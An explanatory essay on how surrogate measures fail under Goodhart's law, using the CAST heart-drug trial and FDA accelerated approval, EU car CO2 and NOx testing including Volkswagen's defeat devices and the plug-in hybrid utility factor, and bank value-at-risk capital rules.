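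Encainide and flecainide probably had such a second path. They block the sodium channels that start each heartbeat in the muscle cells, which quiets stray beats but also slows the electrical signal. In muscle that is scarred or short of blood, a slow signal can circle back and trigger a new, dangerous rhythm. Maloney explained at the time that a drug can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make fibrillation more likely when the heart's blood supply fails. The investigators reported in 1991 that they did not know the mechanism. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarring and poor blood supply, and notes that only a minority of the patients had their arteries reopened or bypassed.

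The first path may not have existed either. Extra beats could be a sign of a damaged heart without causing many deaths, so suppressing them would achieve nothing. The trial cannot separate the two explanations because it measured only the total effect. The drugs did suppress the beats, but this did not save patients. In the terms used for the Warsaw landing, the false statement was in K, the assumptions about how the world behaves.

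A drug can also help in ways that the substitute measurement misses. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drugs, reduce deaths after a heart attack, and according to Maloney this seems to have little to do with suppressing extra beats. A company that screened compounds only by how well they suppressed extra beats could have rejected a good drug. It would also have favoured the strongest suppressors, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

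Philosophers of medicine disagree about what went wrong. In the standard reading, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* takes from Howick, the case shows that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that the manufacturers' financial interests distorted the evidence, so the case reveals little about mechanistic reasoning itself. Maloney's earlier complaint that advertisements played down the drugs' tendency to cause arrhythmias supports Holman. But advertising does not explain why the lorcainide investigators, who saw nine deaths, still judged the drug by its effect on rhythm.

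### Counting deaths instead

The FDA and the manufacturers narrowed the approved use of encainide and flecainide to life-threatening arrhythmias. Heart researchers began judging such drugs by whether they reduced deaths. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* calls the trial "hugely influential".

A specification based on deaths is much closer to the goal, but it requires thousands of patients where a surrogate trial might need dozens. In slow diseases it also takes years, and patients whose first treatment fails usually move on to others, which makes it hard to tell how the first one affected their survival. Counting deaths also leaves out how patients feel, so researchers may need to measure quality of life as well.

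The new caution also went beyond the evidence. All the patients in the trial had had heart attacks. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide* argues that guidelines still extended the warning to related drugs and to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there were no relevant data. Later trials then excluded those people, so the data that might have corrected the guidelines never appeared.

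### When a surrogate is good enough

In 1989, the year the investigators stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. A valid surrogate, in his definition, is one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $M$ for the surrogate measurement and $T$ for the true outcome. Prentice's criteria are usually given as four conditions:

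1. The treatment affects $M$.
2. The treatment affects $T$.
3. $M$ predicts $T$.
4. Once $M$ is known, the treatment adds no further information about $T$:

$$P(T \mid M, Z) = P(T \mid M)$$

If blood pressure were a perfect surrogate for strokes, two patients with the same blood pressure would have the same risk of a stroke, even if only one of them had reached that blood pressure by taking a drug. The fourth condition is hard to satisfy because it requires the drug to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Almost every drug has more than one effect, and a single side effect that changes survival is enough to violate the condition.

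Checking the condition is also difficult. Researchers need a trial large enough to measure the true outcome, which is the trial the surrogate was supposed to replace. If they find no remaining treatment effect, there may be none, or the trial may have been too small to detect it. The check also compares patients who reach the same blood pressure with and without a drug, and randomisation doesn't make those groups alike. Those who needed the drug may have been sicker to begin with. A surrogate that meets the condition for one drug may also not meet it for another, which can have different side effects.

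Around 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and other statisticians developed a less demanding method that uses many trials at once. For each trial $i$, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $\alpha_i$, and its effect on the outcome, $\beta_i$, and then fit a line:

$$\beta_i = a + b\,\alpha_i + \text{error}$$

The fit, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in treatments' effects on the outcome that is explained by their effects on the surrogate. An $R^2$ of 1 would let researchers predict a drug's effect on survival exactly from its effect on the surrogate, while an $R^2$ of 0.25 would leave three quarters of the variation unexplained. The method can still work when treatments affect the outcome in some ways that bypass the surrogate, as long as those effects do not vary much from one treatment to another.

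The method also distinguishes whether patients whose tumours shrink live longer from whether drugs that shrink more tumours extend life by more. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer simply because they were healthier to start with, so regulators need an answer to the second question. For the common cancer surrogates, a drug's larger effect on the surrogate does not reliably mean a larger effect on survival. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the association with survival or quality of life as weak to moderate. The method needs a set of finished trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, so it is least useful for a new disease or a new type of drug, where regulators most want a shortcut.

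### Accelerated approval

Since 1992, the United States has had a way to contain the risks of approving drugs on uncertain surrogates. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced during the AIDS epidemic, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate, but must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If not, the FDA can withdraw the approval. The FDA had granted 333 accelerated approvals based on surrogates by 30 June 2025, according to its *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025). Each approval covers one indication, meaning the use of a drug for a particular group of patients, so one drug can have several.

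Cancer drugs account for most accelerated approvals. In the scheme's first 25 years, 72% of the cancer indications were based on trials with no comparison group, and most of those trials measured how often tumours shrank, according to *Accelerated approval in oncology* by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

The FDA approved Zepzelca, a drug for small cell lung cancer, in June 2020 because it shrank tumours, but this surrogate proved misleading. The confirmatory trial assigned 724 people to Zepzelca, to a lower dose of it with another drug, or to standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on chemotherapy, as Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. Severe side effects were less common on Zepzelca than on chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew the approval for previously treated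 patients on 30 September 2026. The drug remains approved as maintenance treatment in combination with a second drug, based on a separate trial.

The number of these drugs found to help patients depends on how benefit is defined. The Harvard researchers Edward Cliff, Ian Liu and Aaron Kesselheim studied 46 cancer indications approved between 2013 and 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. They defined benefit as longer survival or better quality of life, and 20 of the 46 (43%) had met that standard. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval and withdrawn ten, while seven were still awaiting results. At least nine were therefore converted without a demonstrated benefit to patients.

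The gap arises because confirmatory trials often use surrogates too. Of the 48 conversions the three researchers found between 2013 and 2023, AACR reports that 40% were based on overall survival and 44% on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Most of the others relied on tumour shrinkage again. The agency therefore often checked one surrogate against another. Cliff pointed out that once the agency converts an approval, it loses much of its power to demand further trials.

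A drug without a demonstrated benefit may still be useful. Naci and colleagues examined 90 cancer indications approved between 2012 and 2020. Trials had shown longer survival for 27 and no survival benefit for 30, and the effect on survival was still unknown for the other 33. The uncertainty extends beyond accelerated approval. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* found a survival benefit for 32% of the 392 cancer indications that the FDA approved by any route between 2006 and 2023, and another 33% had not been tested for one. Accelerated approval requires the company to run another trial, but RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a July 2026 study in which most adult cancer approvals of the past two decades were regular approvals that expanded a drug's use on the basis of surrogates.

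### The 2022 reform and its enforcement

That obligation was often weak in practice. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *New Draft Guidance From FDA* that more than a year after approval, some companies had not finished planning their confirmatory trial or had enrolled nobody. Withdrawal could be slow when a company resisted. A trial of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, failed in 2019, but the FDA did not get the drug off the market until April 2023. One doctor who lobbied for reform told BTPM (2023) that the public hearings on Makena seemed to push Congress to act.

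In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval and to set conditions on its design. Companies must report progress every six months, and the agency can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug whose trial fails, according to AIS Health's *New Law Could Make Accelerated Approval Stricter, If FDA Enforces It*. Withdrawals had become more common by then. The FDA's *Withdrawn* lists six cancer indications from before 2020 and 25 from 2020 to 2024.

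The FDA has since tightened its approach, though much of the new guidance is still in draft. In January 2025 it proposed criteria for deciding when a trial counts as under way. Its broader draft guidance on accelerated approval, from 2024, was still not final in May 2026 (Clinical Leader, 2026). In a further draft in June 2026, the agency preferred clinical endpoints where feasible and treated surrogates as an alternative. Arnold & Porter think this could signal a wider shift (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). In September 2026 Merck and Daiichi Sankyo gave up seeking accelerated approval for a lung cancer drug after the agency indicated that their data would not support it (Fidler, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*, 2026).

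Required studies also run late outside accelerated approval. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, on condition that its maker run a safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the company had enrolled 21 by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, a risk the study was supposed to assess.

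### Early access or proof

Supporters of accelerated approval argue that people with a fatal disease cannot wait for survival data. Imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia, reached patients early through accelerated approval. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* adds that tumour shrinkage is an objective measure that doctors and patients value. It cites Libtayo, which shrank tumours, often for a year or more, in about a quarter of patients with an advanced skin cancer for which no other drug had proved effective. Withdrawals can also be mistaken, or at least premature. Mylotarg, a leukaemia drug, was withdrawn in 2011, but the FDA approved it again in 2017 at a lower dose.

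Critics answer that patients also die, or spend their last months on side effects, because an ineffective drug replaced a better one. A study of five cancers, reported by RAPS, found that more than a quarter of patients received drugs whose approvals the FDA later withdrew. Doctors responded to the evidence before the FDA acted. The drugs made up 35.5% of new treatments before the negative trials appeared, and 15.7% between then and withdrawal.

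Naci and colleagues estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs early through accelerated approval and gained a total of 76,164 years of life. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, provided 68% of the gain. But 48% of the patients took drugs for indications with no survival benefit, and patients appeared to lose years of life on the lymphoma drugs. Medicare paid an additional $263,371 per year of life gained.

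These figures depend on assumptions that bias them in both directions. When the records did not show which use a drug had been prescribed for, the researchers assumed it was the one with a survival benefit, which makes accelerated approval look better. They assumed no gain where no survival data existed, which makes it look worse. They also counted only older patients, and only years lived up to the end of 2022.

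Even so, the study is strong evidence for supporters on a few drugs and for critics on the typical drug. Much of the disagreement would matter less if confirmatory trials were faster, but they tend to be slowest for the drugs that do not work. Tibau Martorell and colleagues, in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, found that cancer drugs with a survival benefit took a median of 2.15 years to go from accelerated to full approval, while those without one took 3.70 years. Patients therefore had more time to start taking the less effective drugs. When Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life gained fell by about a third.

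## Car emission tests and driving on the road

Drivers can discover that a car burns more fuel than its official figure by keeping their fuel receipts, whereas it took a trial of more than a thousand patients to show that drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats could kill. In the European Union, the official figure comes from a laboratory test in which a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds while the car's wheels turn on rollers. Cars can be compared because they are all tested under the same conditions. The test also measures carbon dioxide (CO2), which rises in proportion to the fuel burned, so a car that uses 20% more fuel than its official figure also emits about 20% more CO2.

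Buyers use the official figures to choose a car, and many governments use them to set car tax. Under standards adopted in 2009, the EU also uses them to check whether the average CO2 emissions of a manufacturer's new cars meet its legal target. A manufacturer that misses the target pays €95 per car for every gram per kilometre over it.

### The NEDC and its tolerances

Until 2017 the laboratory test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). It lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 km at an average of about 34 km/h. The car stood still for roughly a quarter of the time, took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h and drove at 120 km/h only briefly. The air conditioning was off, and the laboratory was between 20 and 30 °C.

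Manufacturers had many legal ways to get a better result. Before the laboratory test, their engineers let a car coast down on a track to measure its air and rolling resistance, and this measurement set the resistance of the laboratory rollers. They could choose a very smooth track and the tyres that rolled most easily. The test weight went up in steps, so removing a few kilograms could put a car in a lighter class. The battery could start full and finish emptier, so the engine did not have to recharge it during the test. The manufacturer could then declare a CO2 figure up to 4% lower than the one measured.

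The test cycle also influenced how engineers designed cars. A stop-start system, which switches the engine off when the car is stationary, saves more fuel in a test with long stops than on a motorway. It still saves fuel on the road, but less than the official figure implies.

The gap between cars' official CO2 emissions and their emissions on the road widened between 2001 and 2016. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) compared official figures with the fuel records that drivers log on the German website Spritmonitor.de. Cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than in the test. For cars registered in 2016, when the gap peaked, the excess was about 37%. If average official emissions fell from 170 to 120 g/km over that period, which is close to what the EU recorded, emissions on the road would have fallen only from 177 to 164 g/km, or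 7% instead of 29%.

The NEDC stayed almost the same throughout, so an unrealistic test would not by itself explain why the gap grew. Some of the growth came from equipment that was switched off during the test, such as air conditioning, becoming more common. But the rewards for a low figure also grew, first through CO2-based taxes and then through the 2009 standards, and manufacturers learned to use the test's tolerances more fully. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since manufacturers could lower the test figure without falsifying data or lowering emissions on the road by as much.

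### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Volkswagen's diesel scandal was a case of fraud, and it concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs, rather than CO2. Software in the cars recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the exhaust cleaning properly only during the test. American and European law both ban such "defeat devices", so the cars broke one part of the specification while meeting its numerical limit in the laboratory.

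On-road measurements exposed the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the research organisation where Díaz and her co-authors work, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable gas analysers. In May 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within the limit, so it was possible to meet the limit on the road. When California's regulator investigated, Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, then admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the cheating software, and the company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017.

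In another case, it was harder to tell fraud from legal optimisation. Several manufacturers programmed diesel cars to reduce exhaust cleaning outside a moderate temperature range, and said that this protected the engine. European law allows exceptions for engine protection. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that allowed full exhaust cleaning only between 15 and 33 °C was a defeat device, and that the exception could not cover a device that would be active for most of the year in normal driving.

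### New tests from 2017

The EU responded by redefining both tests. The Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC for measuring CO2 and fuel consumption, for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. It is still a laboratory test, but it lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 km and reaches 131 km/h, and the car stands still for about half as large a share of the time as in the NEDC. It also accounts for optional equipment and any charge the battery loses.

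The WLTP removed much of the old gap. Among Spritmonitor.de users, Díaz and colleagues found an excess of 11 to 12% for petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars registered between 2021 and 2023. This figure should be compared with 37% because both come from the same website. However, the excess has been rising slowly.

The change of test also gave manufacturers a temporary incentive to report high CO2 emissions. The EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from each manufacturer's first WLTP results, so high starting figures would make those targets easier to meet. In July 2018 the Commission, the EU's executive, reported that manufacturers were declaring CO2 figures on average 4.5% higher than they had measured. Legislators then based the starting point on measured values.

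The EU added a test called Real Driving Emissions (RDE) for NOx and soot particles. The car carries portable analysers for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads in towns, in the country and on motorways. Software can't easily recognise such a drive as a test. The Commission began work on RDE in 2011, after its own researchers found high NOx emissions from diesels on the road, and the Volkswagen scandal later hastened the change. RDE sets no limit on CO2, and the official CO2 figure still comes from the laboratory.

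### The conformity factor

RDE did not hold cars to the same limit on the road as in the laboratory. It multiplied the limit by a conformity factor (CF):

$$\text{limit on the road} = \text{CF} \times \text{limit in the laboratory}$$

The laboratory limit for NOx from diesel cars was 80 mg/km. The first factor, 2.1, allowed 168 mg/km on the road. It applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars two years later. A stricter factor followed for new models in 2020. The Commission had set it at 1.5 but lowered it to 1.43, or about 114 mg/km, before it took effect. In 2023 it reduced the factor again, to 1.1, or 88 mg/km.

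The Commission gave two reasons for the tolerance. Manufacturers needed time to redesign their cars, which explains why the factor started as high as 2.1. Portable analysers are also less accurate than laboratory ones, which explains why the factor did not go straight to 1 afterwards. Although an analyser can err in either direction, the tolerance always favoured the manufacturer.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the European Parliament and the member states had set the 80 mg/km limit and that the Commission could not raise it by writing technical rules for a test. The EU's General Court agreed in December 2018 and annulled the factors, though they stayed in force pending appeal. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in January 2022, ruling that the cities had no right to bring the case because the rules did not directly concern them. It did not decide whether the Commission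 had exceeded its powers.

Roadside surveys have since found much lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test than from earlier ones. Even with its generous tolerance, the road test was therefore an improvement on the strict laboratory limit, which cars routinely exceeded in traffic.

### Plug-in hybrids and the utility factor

For CO2, the gap returned with plug-in hybrids, which made up 9.7% of new cars in 2025 according to the European Environment Agency. These cars have a combustion engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. The laboratory tests each car twice, once in a mode that runs the battery down and once in a mode that relies on the engine. Regulators then combine the two results:

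$$\text{official CO}_2 = \text{UF} \times (\text{battery-mode CO}_2) + (1-\text{UF}) \times (\text{engine-mode CO}_2)$$

The utility factor (UF) is the share of distance that regulators assume people drive in battery mode. Changing it changes a car's official emissions figure, even if the car and its laboratory results stay the same. A car that emits nothing in battery mode and 160 g/km in engine mode has an official figure of 0.20 × 160 = 32 g/km with a UF of 0.80, and 0.75 × 160 = 120 g/km with a UF of 0.25.

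The NEDC had a similar assumption, that drivers would cover 25 km on the engine between charges. Under the WLTP, the factor depends on $d$, the distance the car can travel in battery mode:

$$\text{UF}(d) = 1 - \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{10} c_i \left(\frac{d}{d_n}\right)^i\right)$$

The $c_i$ are constants, and $d_n$ is a scaling distance, originally 800 km. A longer range raises the UF and so lowers the official figure. The curve came from statistics on how far people drive in a day, and in effect assumed that they charged about once a day. This domain assumption (K) was false for many owners, who charge less often. Company-car drivers, for example, may have a card that pays for petrol, which gives them less reason to charge.

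A second assumption, that the engine stays off in battery mode, was also wrong. The engine can start, for instance, when the driver accelerates hard and the electric motor is too weak on its own. Plötz, Gnann and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*, found that cars on the road used an average of 2.8 litres of fuel per 100 km in battery mode, or 64 g/km of CO2, and 7.4 litres in engine mode. Drivers covered about 40% of their total distance in battery mode, but only about a quarter of their total distance with the engine off. Charging more often therefore helps less than expected, because even a plug-in hybrid that its owner always charged would burn about 2.8 litres per 100 km.

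### What the fuel monitors recorded

Regulators can measure the gap between official and real-world fuel use because, since January 2021, the EU has required new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars to carry a monitor that records total fuel burned and distance driven. Plug-in hybrids also record the distance and fuel in each mode. Garages read the data during servicing, some cars send it wirelessly, and inspection centres have collected it since 2023. Owners may refuse to share it. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2024) explains that the European Commission has to compare these records with the official figures and aim to keep the gap from growing. Bank supervisors similarly check a risk model's forecasts against actual losses.

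The first results, published in 2024, covered 617,194 cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7% more CO2 than their official figures and diesels 18.1% more, as CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* reports. Díaz and colleagues later used records from about 7.8 million cars and weighted them to match the mix of new cars sold:

| Year of registration | Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrids: excess over official CO2 | Plug-ins: excess over official CO2 | Plug-ins: road emissions as a multiple of official | Share of that year's plug-ins in the data |
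|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% | 3.7 | 54% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% | 4.2 | 38% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% | 5.0 | 16% |

The campaign group Transport & Environment calculated similar multiples in T&E's *Smoke screen*, 3.5 for 2021 and 4.9 for 2023, from over 800,000 plug-ins.

The European Environment Agency released the newest records, which run to 2024, in September 2026 as *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans*. After cleaning, they cover 9,033,892 cars registered between 2021 and 2024. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* calculates that the 220,000 plug-ins registered in 2024 averaged 145 g/km on the road, against 24 g/km in the test. This was only 14% less than the 169 g/km that conventional cars averaged on the road.

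The multiple for the latest year may fall as more records arrive, because cars that send data wirelessly enter the records sooner and tend to be expensive models. Among ordinary cars registered in 2023, weighting the sample to match sales reduced the excess from about 23% to 19%. T&E adjusted for the plug-ins sold that year and got a multiple of about four, while Díaz and colleagues used a different weighting method and got five. Both estimates put the excess for plug-ins far above that for any other type of car.

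The gap grew even though the cars' electric range improved. T&E found that average range rose by 25% between the 2021 and 2023 cars and that official emissions fell by 26%, while emissions on the road rose by 5%. The formula gives cars with a longer range lower official emissions, and manufacturers increased range by fitting bigger batteries, often in bigger cars. Plug-ins with more than 75 km of range were 28% heavier than those with 45 to 75 km, had engines a third more powerful, and emitted more on the road.

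Díaz and colleagues report that official average emissions for all new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but they estimate that emissions on the road fell by 15%. Leaving out zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16% and estimated on-road emissions by 1%. Nearly all the reduction on the road came from people buying fully electric cars.

### Two corrections and a freeze

In 2023 the Commission adopted two corrections to the utility factor that keep the formula but increase $d_n$. The first raised $d_n$ from 800 to 2,200 km, for new models from 2025 and for all new plug-ins from 2026. The second, to 4,260 km, was due two years later. Only the ratio $d/d_n$ affects the utility factor, so after the first correction a car needs 2.75 times the range to get the same value.

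The table shows the effect on a car with 80 km of range, again assuming 0 g/km in battery mode and 160 g/km in engine mode. The last column gives Plötz and colleagues' estimate of how far actual fuel use would exceed the official figure if regulators applied each curve to plug-ins registered from 2021 to 2023.

| Curve | $d_n$ | UF at 80 km | Official CO2 of the example car | Average excess on the road |
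|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 km | 0.865 | 22 g/km | over 300% |
| First correction | 2,200 km | 0.586 | 66 g/km | about 100% |
| Second correction | 4,260 km | 0.379 | 99 g/km | about 40% |
| Same gap as petrol and diesel cars | about 7,200 km | 0.249 | 120 g/km | about 20% |

T&E puts the excess after the second correction at 18%, so estimates from the same monitors vary a good deal. T&E also calculates that the average UF would then be 36%, slightly below the roughly 40% of distance that people already drive in battery mode. Official emissions would still be too low because the test records hardly any fuel use in that mode. A further cut in the UF would therefore partly compensate for an error in the battery-mode figure. That may be the practical solution, but the UF would no longer match how people use their cars.

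Carmakers asked the Commission to stop after the first correction. The presidents of the European carmakers' and suppliers' associations argue in a letter, Källenius and Zink (2026), *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, that the technology is improving fast, with an average range of 78.4 km in 2024, about 10 km more than the year before. They add that manufacturers have invested billions on the basis of the existing rules, that the industry is already losing jobs, and that a stricter factor would put most plug-ins above 50 g/km, the threshold for various incentives. They also say drivers' habits depend on charging points and electricity prices. The electric share of driving ranges from about 15% in Romania to almost 50% in Scandinavia, so they think governments should make charging easier instead of penalising the car.

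The argument about investment is fair, since a manufacturer that designed a car for one formula loses money when regulators change it. The argument about range is weaker. When Plötz and colleagues looked only at long-range plug-ins, they found that a larger correction was needed. Manufacturers cannot control drivers' habits, but they do choose how powerful the electric motor is. Even the Scandinavian share is below the 0.586 that the first correction assumes for a car with 80 km of range.

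The German carmakers' association, the VDA, had also proposed ways to bring real driving into line with the old assumption. Cars could show drivers their electric share on a display, or force them to charge at least every 500 km. Plötz and colleagues estimated that the display would cut average real-world emissions, which were around 140 g/km, by at most 7 g/km, and that compulsory charging would cut them by another 2 or 3 g/km.

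Campaigners reply that the factor exists to make official figures match emissions on the road, so a known error in it needs correcting whatever the state of the industry. A low official figure also lets a manufacturer sell fewer fully electric cars. T&E calculates that without the corrections, carmakers could meet their targets with 45% electric cars instead of 58%. It also calculates that the error saved four car groups more than €5 billion in fines between 2021 and 2023, but this assumes that they would have sold the same cars if regulators had counted real emissions, which is unlikely. Plötz and colleagues used a model based on German government projections and found that dropping only the second correction would add 7 million tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2045, while dropping both would add 23 to 25 million.

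In June 2026 the Commission said that the second correction would take effect on 29 November, the day Euro 7, the EU's new emission standard, began to apply to new car models. On 28 November, however, the Commission proposed to freeze the factor at its 2025 level until 1 January 2030 for plug-ins with at least 80 km of electric range. *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), a Reuters report published by Tuoi Tre News, gives the Commission's reasons as "temporary short-term flexibility" for manufacturers and an incentive for longer ranges. If T&E's figures still hold for the newest models, the freeze would favour the plug-ins with the largest gap.

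The freeze was not yet law in early December. The Commission wanted it to apply retroactively from 29 November, but the member states and the European Parliament could still object (Business Quarter, *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes*, 2026). LeRaffl (2026), a pseudonymous analyst writing in *Good on Paper*, dates the vote in the committee of national representatives to 8 December. The Commission plans to update the factor regularly from 2030, using monitoring data. The data should arrive faster by then, because Euro 7 requires cars to send it wirelessly.

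Parliament is considering a more open way to relax the rules. On 4 November, its environment committee voted 48 to 30 to lower the cut in new cars' CO2 required by 2035 from 100% to 87.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). The public can see from a lower target how much more CO2 the law permits, whereas a frozen utility factor leaves the target unchanged and the additional CO2 appears only in the monitoring data.

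## Bank risk measures before and after the 2008 crisis

Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks use their own models to calculate the official figure for the risk of losses on traded shares, bonds and derivatives, whereas a car's official CO2 figure comes from a test that regulators designed. The risk figure determines how much capital a bank needs. Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Regulators want the bank to have enough capital to survive a crisis. The bank usually prefers less because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders, so it has a reason to want a low figure from its own model.

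### Value-at-risk and the 1996 rules

The usual measure was value-at-risk (VaR), which JPMorgan helped to popularise by publishing its method in 1994. A bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is the loss it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. In general, if $L$ is the loss over some period, VaR at level $\alpha$ is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least $\alpha$:

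$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{x : \Pr(L \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

Statisticians call such a number a quantile. Banks estimate it from past price movements. One method is to apply each day's market changes over the past year or more to the bank's current holdings and rank the resulting losses.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on standards that their countries then write into law, turned VaR into a capital requirement. A bank with an approved model had to hold the larger of its latest VaR and a multiple $m$ of its average VaR over the past 60 trading days:

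$$\text{capital}_t = \max\left(\text{VaR}_{t-1},\; m \times \frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\text{VaR}_{t-i}\right)$$

The rule used 99% VaR over ten days, and $m$ was at least 3. Banks could estimate the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. A bank with an average one-day VaR of $30 million would have a ten-day VaR of about $95 million and need about $285 million of capital.

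The multiplier was a form of containment from the start, since it allowed for errors in the models. Gerhard Stahl gave it a mathematical justification in 1997. If losses follow a bell curve, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations. For any symmetric distribution with a finite standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a loss greater than $k$ standard deviations to $1/(2k^2)$, which equals 1% when $k$ is 7.07. That is 3.03 times the bell-curve figure, so tripling VaR covers almost any such distribution. But the argument assumes that the bank knows the standard deviation, and a bank that estimates it from a calm year will get too low a figure for a crisis.

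### Two bonds and a missing tail

VaR also has a fault that better data cannot fix. Suppose a bond loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing. Its VaR at the 95% level is 0, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. If two such bonds default independently, the chance that at least one defaults is $1 - 0.96^2$, or 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. In this case VaR makes diversification look riskier, even though holding two different bonds is safer than putting the same money into one.

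Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. For one bond, those are the 4% of cases in which it defaults and loses 100, and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so ES is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 80. For the pair, both bonds default in 0.16% of cases and exactly one defaults in another 7.68%. The worst 5% consist of the 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100, so ES is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2.

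| Measure at the 95% level | One bond | Sum for two separate bonds | The pair together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| ES | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent":

- A combined portfolio is no riskier than the sum of its parts (subadditivity).
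- Doubling every position doubles the risk.
- A portfolio that always loses at least as much as another is at least as risky.
- Adding a sum of cash reduces the risk by that sum.

ES has all four properties, while VaR lacks subadditivity. A bank that sets limits for each trading desk could give the two bonds to two desks, see a VaR of 0 at both, and conclude that it has no risk. For most ordinary shares and currencies, VaR is subadditive at high confidence levels. Subadditivity fails mainly for positions with rare, large losses, such as holding bonds that seldom default or selling options that pay out only in a crash.

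A VaR limit also encourages traders to take those positions. If the bond in the example lost 10,000 instead of 100, its VaR would still be 0, while its ES would rise to 8,000. A trader with a VaR limit could buy any quantity of a single such bond and collect the interest without breaching the limit.

### The back-test

To see whether a model's forecasts are right, supervisors compare them with what happened. The 1996 test, which the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out, counts exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its VaR. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three in a year of 250 trading days. The count determines the multiplier:

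| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for a model that really covers 98% of days | Chance for one that covers 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The last two columns show how weak the test is. A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate stays in the green zone 44% of the time. A stricter threshold would catch more bad models but also penalise more of the accurate ones, so the Committee used three zones instead of a pass mark. In the yellow zone, the bank must show that its model is sound, and in the red zone the increase is meant to be automatic.

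The Committee sized the yellow-zone increases in the multiplier to bring a faulty model back to 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. On a bell curve, the 99% quantile is 1.14 times the 98% quantile, so the multiplier has to rise by about 14%, from 3 to roughly 3.4.

The test uses one-day VaR rather than the ten-day VaR that sets the capital requirement, because a bank's holdings change too much over ten days for a meaningful comparison. The probabilities in the table also assume that exceptions occur independently, but in practice they cluster because volatile days follow one another.

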